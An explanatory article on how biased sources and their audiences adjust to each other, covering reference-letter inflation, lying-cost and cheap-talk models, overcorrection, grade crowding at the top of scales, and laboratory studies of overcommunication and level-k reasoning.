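# How a biased source responds when its audience corrects for the bias, and the overcorrection problem

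## What it means for a source to anticipate correction

A biased source knows a fact that its audience wants to know, and would gain if the audience believed or did something other than what the fact supports. Sellers, lobbyists, job referees and company managers are often in this position, as are some AI systems that people ask for advice. Economists and political scientists study such exchanges as sender–receiver games, in which one party observes something and sends a message to another, who then acts. The audience usually knows about the bias and corrects for it. The subject is hard because the source can anticipate this correction. A source that expects its audience to discount its claims has a reason to exaggerate them, and an audience that works this out has a reason to discount them further.

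Letters of reference are a common example. A professor who wants her student to get a job knows that hiring committees discount praise, so she praises more. In *Some Historical Perspectives on Reference Inflation*, published by the American Association of University Professors, the historian Peter Stearns traces American letters from the 1930s, when a referee could still write that a teacher's pupils "never excel". In 1966 the psychologist George Siskind found specific criticism in only 6 percent of references for medical interns. By 1988 two other psychologists were asking "Where are the other 90%?", because letters had begun to put everybody in the top tenth.

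Anticipated discounting is only part of Stearns's explanation for inflated praise, and probably not how the inflation began. He traces it to competition for college places in the 1960s and to teachers' new wish to encourage students rather than sort them. Writers and readers began adjusting to each other later. Once praise was everywhere, a mild criticism could ruin a candidate's chances, and referees came to feel that fairness to their own students required them to write as everyone else did.

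### The parties and the quantities

The professor is the source, or sender, and the committee is the audience, or receiver. The state is what the professor knows and the committee wants to know, in this case the student's ability on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the true figure is 70. The letter is the message, and for simplicity it is also a number. The committee uses the letter to estimate the student's ability, and it offers a better job when its estimate is higher.

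The student's true rating is 70, but the professor would like the committee to treat the student as an 80. Those 10 points are her bias, the gap between the action the source wants and the action that would be best for the audience. Her exaggeration is the difference between the number she writes and the true 70. The discount is the committee's adjustment for the bias, which may be a fixed number of points, as in the story below, or a reduced weight on the letter. If a letter that is 10 points stronger raises the committee's estimate by only 5, the committee's response weight is one half.

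### Best response and equilibrium

A party's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what it expects the other party to do. A naive committee takes letters literally, so the professor's best response is to write 80. After seeing how its recruits turn out, the committee notices that the letters are 10 points too high and becomes sophisticated, meaning that it asks what the professor would write about each kind of student. Its best response is now to subtract 10. The professor expects this and writes 90. The extra 10 points are strategic exaggeration, since their only purpose is to offset a discount. Once the committee catches up, it subtracts 20.

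In an equilibrium, each party's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither party's expectations are wrong. The example so far has no equilibrium. Whatever fixed discount the committee adopts, the professor wants to exaggerate by 10 points more, and whatever exaggeration she adopts, the committee wants to discount by exactly that amount. The exaggeration and the discount keep growing until she rates every student 100 and the committee learns nothing from the letters.

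Now suppose the professor dislikes exaggerating, and dislikes each further point more than the one before. Each round then adds less exaggeration than the last. With a moderate dislike, her exaggeration goes from about 7 points to 11 to 14, and approaches 20. These figures assume that her discomfort grows with the square of the exaggeration, that her disappointment grows with the square of the distance between the committee's estimate and 80, and that she gives the discomfort half the weight. At 20 she writes 90, the committee takes off 20, and its estimate is 70. She would still prefer 80, but one more point of praise would increase her discomfort more than it reduced her disappointment. The committee has no reason to change its correction either, because its estimate is accurate.

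Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, gives the general conditions. The source's message must be the best one for it in every state, the audience's action must be the best one after every message, and the audience must form its beliefs from what the source actually does, using Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. A rational audience's beliefs after hearing the message equal, on average, its beliefs before, so professors cannot raise the committee's opinion of students in general by habitually praising them. Referees bear the burden of inflating their praise and as a group gain nothing from it, but a referee who stopped alone would be at a disadvantage. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, explains that an audience that expects inflated messages would take a true one for an inflated one and underrate the honest source's news.

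### Three settings

The professor's discomfort is an example of a lying cost, which is anything that makes a source worse off for reporting falsely. Kartik lists penalties after an audit, the time a manager spends falsifying accounts, and an aversion to lying. When lying has such costs, reports can convey much information even though they are inflated, but if the scale has a maximum, the best cases cluster there.

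In cheap talk, a source can send any message without penalty, and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a biased source in this setting in effect reports only the range that contains the true value, so a committee might learn "good" or "weak" but never an exact value such as 70.

In persuasion with commitment, also called Bayesian persuasion, the source fixes its reporting procedure in advance and cannot depart from it. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) must report whatever his investigation finds, but he can still raise the conviction rate by choosing which investigation to run. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) gives the example of a professor who recommends every strong student and some weak ones chosen at random. A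 recruiter who knows her rule can still sensibly hire the students she recommends as long as at least half of them are strong.

### Overcorrection on both sides

To overcorrect is to adjust for the other side's distortion by more than its actual size. Either party can do it.

A referee who is new to the custom, or refuses to follow it, writes 70 for a student who deserves a 70. The committee takes off its usual 20 and rates the student 50, although there was no exaggeration to correct. Penn State's *The Paradox of Praise*, a guide for letter writers, quotes a professor at the University of Texas: "Someone who is candid risks damaging their students, because candor is uncommon". Salon (1998) retells a story from the law professor Stephen Carter, who as a Supreme Court clerk came across two letters from the same eminent professor, each calling a different student the brightest in the same class.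 Carter concluded that the only rational course was to discount both entirely. That seems too strong. At most one of the letters was true, but a professor who says this of two students may well not say it of every student, and discounting both letters entirely loses that information.

A writer makes the same mistake by inflating a letter for a sceptical reader when the actual reader takes letters literally. The professor writes 90, expecting the committee to take off 20, but the letter goes to an employer who concludes that the student is a 90, which is 10 points more than even the professor wanted. Stearns repeats a joke that illustrates both errors, in which an American supervisor calls a student the most agile thinker of his generation, while a British one says that a student's work is quite good. The American supervisor has overcorrected if the letter goes to a British committee, and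 an American committee will overcorrect if it gets the British letter. Both supervisors and both committees may have made the right allowance for the letters or readers they usually deal with.

The overcorrection problem is that each side's correction gives the other a reason to enlarge its own. In the escalation described earlier, the committee undercorrects, because it takes off only the exaggeration it found in past letters and so is always one step behind. Suppose it tires of this and takes off 30 while the professor is still exaggerating by 20. If she dislikes exaggeration as much as before, her best response is to go up to about 27. The committee now finds letters running 27 points high and may well feel that its suspicion was nearly right all along, although 7 of those points are her response to the larger discount. The two sides drift back towards 20 if the committee goes on adjusting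 to what it finds, but not if it adds another margin for safety. Meanwhile, the committee has read the honest referee's student, who is still a 70, as a 40.

It is hard to establish how large the errors are in real letters, but readers still give the letters weight. Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, analysed 6,362 letters for 2,227 candidates and found that a recommendation to a top department improved a candidate's first job placement. Some referees recommend more freely than others, and the effect held when the analysis used only the part of a letter's strength that came from who had written it. If hiring departments fully discounted each referee's usual generosity, that part should have little effect, so the finding suggests that they undercorrect. It could also mean that generous referees have better students.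 Other readers have changed what they look for. *Education Research*, a 2026 study of the directors of neurology training programmes, describes some who had given up on the superlatives in medical schools' evaluations and were "screening more for something concerning".

### Lying without deceiving

If the committee ends up at 70, has the professor who wrote 90 done anything wrong to it? *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2020) distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement whose accepted meaning excludes what the speaker knows to be true, regardless of how the audience interprets it. A message is deceptive, by contrast, if it leaves the audience with beliefs further from the truth than another message the speaker could have sent would have. More exactly, the beliefs it produces are a blend of those the better message would have produced and others that rule the truth out.

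On these definitions the 90 is a lie but deceives nobody. Sobel gives the same example of letters that overstate a candidate's abilities to readers who expect the exaggeration and fully discount it, and notes that people sometimes call this "puffery". Everyone can therefore exaggerate while every reader still arrives at the truth. An honest referee's 70 is true but deceives by Sobel's test, because it leads the committee to believe 50 when a 90 would have led it to believe 70.

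In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues produced something close to puffery in the laboratory. A sender made a non-binding promise about how much of $10 they would give a partner, who could accept or take a safe $2. When two senders competed for the partner, the average promise in the first round rose from $4.80 to $5.60, but what partners expected and what senders gave did not change significantly. More than half of the lone senders who promised $6 gave nothing, though few lone senders promised that much. Under competition, fewer than a fifth of those who promised $6 gave nothing, and the promise was worth about as much as a promise of $5.

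Such lying is harmless only if the audience can undo the exaggeration exactly. A recruiter who hears only "recommended" or "not recommended" cannot do this. When the professor recommends a weak student, she both lies and deceives, because a refusal would have told the recruiter the truth. The recruiter misjudges this student even while knowing the correct odds across all students. Sobel points out that when some readers are credulous, an inflated message that accurately informs sophisticated readers deceives the rest.

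### What to ask of each case

Other biased sources differ from the professor, and from one another, in several ways. One is whether distortion has any downside for the source. Without her discomfort, the professor's exaggeration had no stable level. Another is whether the audience knows how large the bias is. The committee could subtract the right 20 points because it had seen how earlier students turned out, but a reader who has to guess will subtract too much from some referees' ratings and too little from others'. Audiences can also be mixed, and a professor who writes one letter for both naive and sophisticated readers cannot pitch it correctly for both.

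It also matters whether the source can commit to a rule for reporting, and whether the audience can commit to a discount that it will not raise whatever it finds later. Lastly, it matters whether the source has a target or always wants the audience's estimate to be higher. The professor wanted her student to pass for an 80, and a committee that believed 90 would have embarrassed her. Many sources have no such limit. As Little proves, when such a source can say anything without penalty, no message can move a rational audience in its favour. The source would send any message that worked, whatever the facts were, so the audience would learn nothing from hearing it.

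## An adviser who pays a price for lying

The professor's exaggeration stopped growing at 20 points. Any source's exaggeration will also stop growing if the penalty for lying rises with the size of the lie, and algebra gives the exact stopping point. Here the source is an adviser, and the audience is a listener who acts on what he tells her.

The adviser knows a number, x, and wants the listener to act as if it were x + b, where b is his bias. He reports x + e, where e is his exaggeration. The listener subtracts a discount, d, and acts on x + e − d. Her action falls short of his target by b + d − e, and he loses the square of that shortfall. He also loses k × e² by lying, where a larger k means that a given lie hurts him more. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) uses the same two losses in one of its worked examples.

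### Where the sequence stops

A slightly larger exaggeration reduces the first loss at a rate of 2(b + d − e) and increases the second at a rate of 2ke. The adviser does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

e = (b + d) / (1 + k).

This formula adds the expected discount to the bias, so an adviser who expects the listener to subtract one more point behaves as if he were one point more biased. But because lying carries a penalty for him, he adds back only 1/(1 + k) of the extra discount, so the escalation can end.

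With b = 1 and k = 0.5, the listener at first believes every word, so d is 0 and the adviser exaggerates by 1/1.5, or 0.67. Once she learns this and subtracts 0.67, he exaggerates by 1.11. When she subtracts 1.11, he goes up to 1.41, and after her next correction to 1.61. Each increase is two-thirds of the one before, so the exaggeration approaches 2 but never passes it. In general it settles at b/k, the only value at which the listener subtracts exactly what the adviser adds. The professor's figures came from the same calculation with a bias of 10.

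If the listener starts too suspicious, the sequence falls to 2 instead, just as it moved back towards 20 after the committee took off 30. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) prove a similar result for a related model, in which the two sides reach the same resting point whether the listener starts by taking reports literally or by ignoring them.

### What the exaggeration costs

At the resting point the listener learns x exactly, so her action is still 1 below the one the adviser wants. He loses 1 for that shortfall and another 0.5 × 2² = 2 for lying, which gains him nothing. Kartik compares this waste to Michael Spence's account of education, in which students pay for schooling that teaches them nothing in order to set themselves apart from weaker students.

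The adviser's total penalty for lying is b²/k, which rises as k falls. Halving k halves the penalty for a lie of any given size, but it also makes him tell lies twice as large. Because the penalty grows with the square of the lie's size, his total penalty doubles. With a bias of 1, the amounts are as follows.

| Cost of lying, k | Settled exaggeration | Price of the lies | Total loss | Loss if he reports honestly once |
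|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 121 |

The exaggeration also takes longer to settle when the penalty for lying, k, is smaller. If the listener starts out trusting the adviser, the exaggeration comes within 5 percent of its final value after eight rounds when k is 0.5, and after 32 rounds when k is 0.1. When k is 0, it grows by a full point each round and never settles.

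An adviser with a sophisticated listener should therefore welcome heavier penalties for his lies. If the listener is trusting, the adviser should resist them, because his loss is then k/(1 + k), which rises with k. Bertomeu and Cheynel also find that senders can prefer heavier penalties for lying, because these limit exaggeration that doesn't benefit them.

### The honesty trap

If the adviser becomes honest but the listener keeps correcting for exaggeration, she misreads him, as the committee misread the honest referee. If he reports x and she still subtracts 2, her action is 3 below his target and he loses 9, instead of the 3 he loses when he exaggerates by 2. If he exaggerates by 1, he loses 4.5.

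He could keep reporting honestly until she notices. If she drops her discount after one honest report, that report loses him 6 more than usual. He then loses 1 per report instead of 3, so he makes up the difference in three more reports. Once she believes him, though, exaggerating by 0.67 would cut his loss from 1 to 0.33, so the escalation starts again unless something commits him to honesty. The listener has little reason to help him, because she learns x either way.

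### A listener who always takes off too much

The committee's excessive suspicion faded only while it kept adjusting its discount to what it found. Suppose instead that the listener always subtracts a quarter more than the exaggeration, to be safe. The adviser's best response is still (b + d)/(1 + k), but d is now 1.25e, so the resting point moves from b/k to b/(k − 0.25). With b = 1 and k = 0.5, he exaggerates by 4 instead of 2. She subtracts 5 and ends up 1 below the truth every time, while his loss rises from 3 to 12.

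If she subtracts 1.5 times the exaggeration she finds, the adviser's exaggeration grows by 0.67 in every round, without limit. It settles only if her proportional overcorrection is smaller than k. An audience that overcorrects can therefore restart an escalation that the penalty for lying had stopped, and it takes less overcorrection to do so when the penalty is small.

Undercorrection does much less harm than overcorrection. A listener who always takes off a quarter too little faces an exaggeration of 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33, and ends up 0.33 above the truth. The listener who took off a quarter too much missed by three times as much, and her adviser exaggerated three times as much. By this reckoning, a listener who is unsure how far to correct, and who minds errors in both directions equally, should lean towards correcting too little.

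### Scales without a top

These results assume that the adviser can always report a higher number. Kartik and colleagues show that if the scale has no upper limit, then under broad conditions there is an equilibrium in which every report is too high, yet a sophisticated listener can work out the exact truth from each one. This holds for any k above zero, however small.

The exaggeration need not be the same for every true figure. If the scale starts at 0, an adviser whose true figure is 0 reports 0, because the listener could not infer anything lower and lying would gain him nothing. Just above 0, the exaggeration grows quickly. With b = 1 and k = 0.5, a true figure of 0.39 produces a report of 1.39, 1.27 produces 2.77, and 4.1 produces 6. Above that, the exaggeration stays close to 2. The listener has to know how the exaggeration varies, because subtracting 2 from every report would make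 her estimates of the lowest figures too low.

Kartik and colleagues also show that a few credulous listeners can restrain an adviser much as a lying cost does, even if he faces no such cost.

### Scales with a top

Grades and star ratings, however, have a maximum. Kartik proves that reports then cannot all reveal the truth, no matter how high the lying cost is. Each case needs a report above its true value to be told apart from the case just below it, so reports reach the maximum before true values do. Kartik therefore concentrates on equilibria in which low cases still get distinct, inflated reports while high cases all get the maximum, and shows that a standard plausibility test rules out the others.

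Suppose a teacher grades students from 0 to 100, their true merit is spread evenly over that range, and she has a bias of 5 points and a k of 0.5. Over most of the scale she exaggerates by about 10 points, so a student who deserves 70 gets 80 and one who deserves 87 gets 97. Employers subtract 10 and judge both correctly. Every student who deserves about 88 or more gets 100, and nobody gets 99. Employers can't tell the students with 100 apart, so they assume each deserves the group's average of about 94. They therefore judge the student who deserves 88 about 6 points too high and the one who deserves 100 about 6 points too low.

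The boundary is at a student just under 88, for whom the teacher is indifferent between two grades. She can write just under 98, which employers read as just under 88, or 100, which they read as 94. Writing 100 brings the employers' estimate close to the teacher's target but is a bigger lie, and her total loss is 75 either way. She prefers to give any better student 100.

The crowd widens when the penalty for lying, k, is smaller. It begins at about 93 when k = 1 and at about 80 when k = 0.25. If her bias is large enough, the teacher gives everyone 100, which takes a bias of 35 points when k = 0.1. On a longer scale with the same bias and k, the crowd is no wider in points, so it includes a smaller share of the cases, as Kartik and colleagues note.

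In the example, the employer does better to read the teacher's inflated grades than to let her make the hiring decision. She would treat every student as 5 points better than they are, which gives a mean squared error of 25. Reading her grades gives an error of about 1.5, all of it from the students bunched at the top. In Kartik's calculations, reading the reports beats handing over the decision for every size of bias once k is at least a quarter. The economist Wouter Dessein had found that handing over the decision is better when lying carries no penalty and the bias is small.

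Refusing to give a grade does not help the teacher either. Kartik extends the model to let a strongly biased adviser stay silent or make a vague claim, such as "between 60 and 90", without penalty. The earlier equilibria still hold if the listener assumes the worst from silence and reads a range as its lowest value. An adviser with anything good to report then does better by reporting it.

University grades are a rough real example. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, an opinion piece for a student newspaper, Rinard (2026) reports that 30 percent of students in Harvard's philosophy courses got A's in 2015–16 and 66 percent did last year. That looks like a growing crowd at the top of a scale, but the model explains only a crowd of fixed size. For the crowd to grow, something else has to change. For example, teachers might mind inflating grades less once their colleagues do it. The figures also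 don't rule out that students' work improved.

Starting next year, Harvard will limit A's to 20 percent of a class plus four students. The quota makes A's rarer but doesn't make teachers less generous, so grades may cluster at A-minus instead. Rinard plans to give an A-minus to everyone who does truly excellent work.

### When the listener does not know the adviser's costs

So far the listener has known b and k exactly. Suppose instead that all advisers have a bias of 1, but half have a k of 0.5 and the other half, who are more scrupulous, have a k of 2. She cannot tell them apart, so she must use one discount for both, which settles at 1. Her estimate is then 0.33 too high with the less scrupulous advisers, who exaggerate by 1.33, and 0.33 too low with the scrupulous ones, who exaggerate by 0.67.

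When the listener doesn't know an adviser's k, the less scrupulous adviser's loss falls from 3 to 1.33, while the scrupulous adviser's rises from 1.5 to 2.67. If advisers differ in bias instead, even an unbiased adviser will exaggerate to offset the suspicion that biased advisers have created.

*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) analyses an adviser who gives advice repeatedly and whose cost of lying stays the same over time and is known only to him. It finds that the mere possibility that an adviser is highly ethical can make unethical advisers worse off.

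### When the price of a lie does not rise

The resting point also depends on the penalty rising with each further point of exaggeration. If the adviser has a bias of 1 and instead faces a constant penalty of 1 per point, his best exaggeration is always the listener's discount plus a half. Each round then adds half a point, and the exaggeration never settles. A constant penalty of 2 or more per point would stop him from exaggerating at all to a trusting listener. A constant penalty therefore either prevents the escalation or lets it continue without limit, while a rising penalty always stops it eventually, though sometimes at a very high level.

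How the adviser responds also depends on his target. If he wants the estimate to be as high as possible, he gains as much from adding a point to his report whatever fixed amount the listener subtracts, so a larger discount does not make him exaggerate more.

It is also debatable whether a lie that fools nobody should carry a cost. *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) assumes that the adviser bears a cost only when he leaves the listener with a different belief from the one his usual way of reporting should have given her. Exaggeration that she expects then carries no cost, and the waste disappears. The honesty trap gets worse, because an adviser who suddenly reports x misleads her by 2 and bears a cost for it. In this model, the cost works like a smaller bias would if messages carried no cost.

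Both kinds of penalty exist in practice. Bertomeu and Cheynel point out that the US securities regulator can punish a company for a material misstatement without evidence that investors relied on it, while courts typically tie damages to the loss it caused.

### Noise, and advisers who understate

Advisers rarely have a perfect measure of the truth. An analyst checks his forecast against his own valuation model, and an auditor checks a rating against an internal score. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu 2026) studies advisers who incur a penalty for departing from a private standard of this kind, which is right on average but contains errors that the listener cannot see. Because of these errors, the listener gives the report a response weight below one. Each point of exaggeration then moves her estimate by less than a point, so the adviser exaggerates less.

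If the errors vary as much as the facts do, and b and k are still 1 and 0.5, her weight falls to 0.71 and the average exaggeration to 1.41. Her uncertainty, measured as variance, still falls by about 85 percent. A larger bias increases the exaggeration but doesn't change that percentage, because she knows the bias and can subtract it.

Reports can also pick up errors on the way, as when they pass through several hands. *Hyperbole, Litotes and Irony* (Gordon and Nöldeke, 2013) shows that the adviser may then understate. Suppose an official reports changes in need to a minister. She wants to change spending by one unit for each unit of need, and he thinks half a unit is enough. Because reports reach her with errors, she reacts cautiously, and if he told the truth she would change spending by 0.8 units for each unit reported. That is still more than he wants, so he understates both increases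 and decreases in need. With a k of 0.5, he reports a change of 10 as about 7.

In general, the adviser understates the facts if the listener, after allowing for noise, would react to the truth more strongly than he wants, and exaggerates them if she would react less strongly than he wants. The figure of 0.8 requires the variance of the errors to be a quarter of the variance of the facts.

Even an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants will therefore exaggerate, because noise makes her respond more cautiously than is good for either of them. With the same noise and the same k, he reports a change of 10 as about 12. This helps her because the errors in transmission stay the same size while the message gets larger. About 15 percent of her original uncertainty remains, compared with 20 percent if he told the literal truth. Gordon and Nöldeke conclude that when advisers exaggerate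 in this way, a listener can be better off with an adviser who minds lying less.

Bertomeu and Cheynel take this to its limit. Their adviser wants to be thought well of, dislikes misleading people, and must report in a language that fits the facts imperfectly, as a list of degrees and job titles fits a person's ability. When the penalty for literal falsehood is high, he keeps to that language despite its flaws. As the penalty shrinks, he corrects for the flaws and his reports come close to revealing everything he knows, but his exaggeration and the total penalty he bears for it both grow without limit. An adviser who could refuse to report probably would. To get nearly full information while keeping that total bearable, they recommend heavy penalties for misleading people and some tolerance for literal untruth.

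If the adviser faces no penalty at all for literal falsehood, nothing ties the adviser's words to the facts. The equilibrium in which inflated reports conveyed almost all of the adviser's information disappears, and only cheap talk remains.

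## An adviser whose words cost nothing

Suppose the adviser faces no penalty for lying, so k is 0. His message then matters to him only through its effect on the listener's action, so he sends whichever message brings that action closest to his target, x + b. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much an adviser in this position can credibly convey. In the example below, the true figure, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the adviser's bias, b, is 0.12.

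### Why exact figures are not credible

When lying carries no penalty, the adviser and the listener endlessly escalate, one inflating exact figures and the other discounting them. Agreeing on a different code does not help, because the adviser will still switch to any message that leads the listener to act on a slightly higher figure, whatever the words are supposed to mean.

He stops only when the next action up would overshoot his target by more than the lower one falls short. Suppose his true figure is 0.13, so he wants 0.25. If he can choose between messages that lead to actions of 0.13 and 0.30, he sends the one that leads to 0.30, which is only 0.05 too high. If the choice is between 0.13 and 0.40, he prefers 0.13, because it is 0.12 too low and 0.40 is 0.15 too high. In general, any two actions must be at least 2b apart, here 0.24, or the adviser will not keep to the message meant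 for the lower one. A few coarse statements can satisfy this condition, but a continuous scale cannot.

### How two words settle

Suppose the adviser can say only "low" or "high", and the listener at first takes the boundary between them to be 0.5. She acts on 0.25 when she hears "low" and on 0.75 when she hears "high". An adviser whose true figure is 0.45 wants her to act on 0.57, which is closer to 0.75, so he says "high", as does every adviser whose figure is above 0.38. Once the listener notices, she lowers her estimates to 0.19 and 0.69. Because "high" now leads to a lower estimate, advisers with figures above 0.32 start to use it. The boundary keeps falling, to 0.29 and then 0.275, but each step is half the size of the one before, and it settles at 0.26.

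At that point "low" covers figures from 0 to 0.26 and leads to an action of 0.13, while "high" covers the rest and leads to 0.63. An adviser whose figure is exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 from each action, so he is indifferent between the two words. An adviser at 0.20 wants 0.32 and prefers 0.13 to 0.63, while one at 0.30 wants 0.42 and prefers 0.63. No adviser gains by switching words, and the listener's action after each word equals the average of the figures it covers.

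"High" is now much less informative, since it covers about three-quarters of all cases, but the exaggeration has stopped even though there is no penalty for lying. The adviser has only two words to choose from, and for the lowest figures, saying "high" would raise the audience's estimate by more than the adviser wants.

A third word falls out of use. If "low", "middle" and "high" each start out covering a third of the scale, then after four rounds of the same adjustment "low" covers only figures below 0.005. In the fifth round nobody uses it, and the boundary between the two remaining words drifts to 0.26.

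### How many words can survive

The number of words that can last depends on the bias. Suppose a boundary at t has an interval of length p below it and one of length q above it. The listener acts on the middle of whichever interval she hears about, so her two actions are t − p/2 and t + q/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (q − p)/4. The adviser at the boundary is indifferent between the two actions only if that point is his target, t + b. This requires q − p = 4b, so each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. In the example, the lengths are 0.26 and 0.74, which differ by 0.48.

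If there are N intervals and the lowest has length p, their lengths add up to Np + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since p has to be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest N that meets this condition is

N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

For b = 0.12 the formula gives 1.6, so the maximum is two.

| Bias, b | Most intervals | Where they meet | Uncertainty left, as a share of the original variance |
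|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 42% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | nowhere | 100% |

The intervals are short at the bottom of the scale and long at the top, so an adviser who wants a high action is most informative when he reports a low figure.

The vagueness hurts both sides. With b at 0.12, the listener's mean squared error is 0.035. The adviser loses the same 0.035, plus 0.014 from his unmet bias. He would still lose the 0.014 if she knew the exact truth, but not the 0.035, so he would be better off if she knew it. He can't fix this by promising to be honest, because as soon as she believed him he would add 0.12 to his report. She would do better to hand him the decision, which would reduce her loss to 0.014, as Dessein's result for small biases implies. In this example,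 handing him the decision is better for her at any bias below about 0.29.

Less informative equilibria exist too. If the listener ignores everything the adviser says, he may as well talk at random, and if he does, she is right to ignore him. Researchers therefore usually compare real behaviour with the most informative equilibrium. The result has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

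### People say more than the theory allows

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender reported a number to another player, the receiver, who chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number. The sender earned most if the action exceeded the secret number by a fixed bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, which both players knew. No pair met twice, and both players saw the secret number after each round.

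A bias of 0.5 allows complete honesty because the secret numbers are two apart. With a bias of 1.2, the sender can credibly reveal only whether the number is in the group 1 and 3 or the group 5, 7 and 9. With a bias of 2, the sender can credibly reveal only whether the number is 1, and with a bias of 4 the sender can credibly reveal nothing. Cai and Wang used correlations to measure how closely reports followed the secret numbers and how closely actions followed the reports.

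| Bias | Number and report, theory | Number and report, laboratory | Report and action, theory | Report and action, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Reports became less informative as the bias grew, which is what Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. But at every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the reports more than it predicts, a pattern economists call overcommunication.

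In the rounds with a bias of 4, receivers as a group undercorrected. Senders reported a 9 in 332 of 580 rounds. The secret number averaged 6.0 in those 332 rounds, so the reports were 3.0 too high on average, but receivers subtracted only 2.4. Reports of 5 were 1.75 too high on average, and receivers subtracted 0.7. Some receivers overcorrected, subtracting the full 4 from a report of 7, although such reports were only 2.9 too high on average.

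This hurt receivers, who averaged 65.8 points when they would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring every report and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9 points, compared with the 29.5 they would have earned if receivers had done that. The reports did contain information, but receivers used it badly. Experience did not help. In a group that played 31 rounds with a bias of 4, receivers averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six.

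Cai and Wang tested whether receivers trusted senders simply because senders knew more. They ran a session in which a tenth of the senders' signals were random draws, and overcommunication was about as strong as before. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found a similar pattern among Taiwanese players.

Trusting a biased adviser can still be worthwhile. In *Do Liars Believe?* (2013), Sheremeta and Shields had 60 students play both sender and receiver. The receiver could keep $10 or make an investment that was equally likely to pay $18 or nothing. The sender knew which it would pay, and earned $13 if the receiver invested. Because the sender gained from the investment either way, in theory the message carries no information. In practice, 36 of the 60 called a bad investment good, but the other 24 told the truth about it, and almost everyone told the truth about a good one. A favourable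 message therefore raised the chance of a good investment from 50 to about 62 percent, which made investing worth about $11.20 on average, more than the $10 the receiver could keep. Forty of the 60 invested after a favourable message, which was the better choice if they could bear the risk.

Exaggeration can also grow with experience. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders with privately known biases advise one receiver on a scale with many possible values. The senders exaggerated from the start, then exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down. Their game differed from Cai and Wang's in several ways, so it is hard to say whether competition, hidden biases or the longer scale was responsible.

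### Thinking a fixed number of steps ahead

One explanation of overcommunication is that people reason through the escalation but stop after a step or two. In level-k reasoning, each player thinks a fixed number of steps ahead and assumes that the other thinks one step fewer. Applied to cheap talk, a level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender exaggerates by the full bias to exploit a believing receiver, and a level-1 receiver subtracts the bias. A level-2 sender expects this subtraction and exaggerates by twice the bias.

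Suppose the secret number is 2, the bias is 1 and the scale runs from 1 to 5. Senders at levels 0, 1 and 2 report 2, 3 and 4. These are the same reports as in the rounds of the escalation, but here each person stops at a particular round. The result is not an equilibrium, because a level-2 sender assumes the receiver is at level 1 and is wrong about any receiver who isn't.

Level-k reasoning explains why reports carry more information than equilibrium predicts. Some senders are honest and others exaggerate by only a step or two, so high reports still tend to come from high numbers. It also explains why receivers correct badly. A report of 4 could come from an honest sender who saw 4, a level-1 sender who saw 3 or a level-2 sender who saw 2. A receiver who subtracts 1 overcorrects if the sender is honest and undercorrects if the sender is level-2.

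Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of their players to levels of this kind, and the resulting mixture, with some random error added, came close to the observed payoffs and correlations. But a rival model, in which players have correct expectations and make mistakes in acting on them, also fitted the data well, so the players' choices alone could not show which model was right.

In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) used an eye tracker to record, every four milliseconds, where senders were looking on the table of payoffs. Their game used secret numbers from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2, and each player took part in 45 rounds. Senders whose reports fitted level 0 concentrated on the payoffs from an action equal to the true number. Senders who fitted level 1 concentrated on the payoffs from the true number plus the bias, and the pattern continued at higher levels.

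Senders also looked at their own payoffs more than the receiver's, and too much at the row for the true number. The receiver does not know which row is the true one, so to work out an equilibrium, a sender has to consider what they would have reported if the number had been different. Senders looked too little at the other rows, which suggests that few of them did this.

The eye tracker also measured the senders' pupils, which widen under stress and mental effort. Senders' pupils widened more just before and after they sent a report when the exaggeration was larger. By combining senders' reports with their eye movements, Wang and colleagues could identify the true number about twice as often as would be possible in equilibrium. They calculated that receivers with this information could have earned 16 to 21 percent more.

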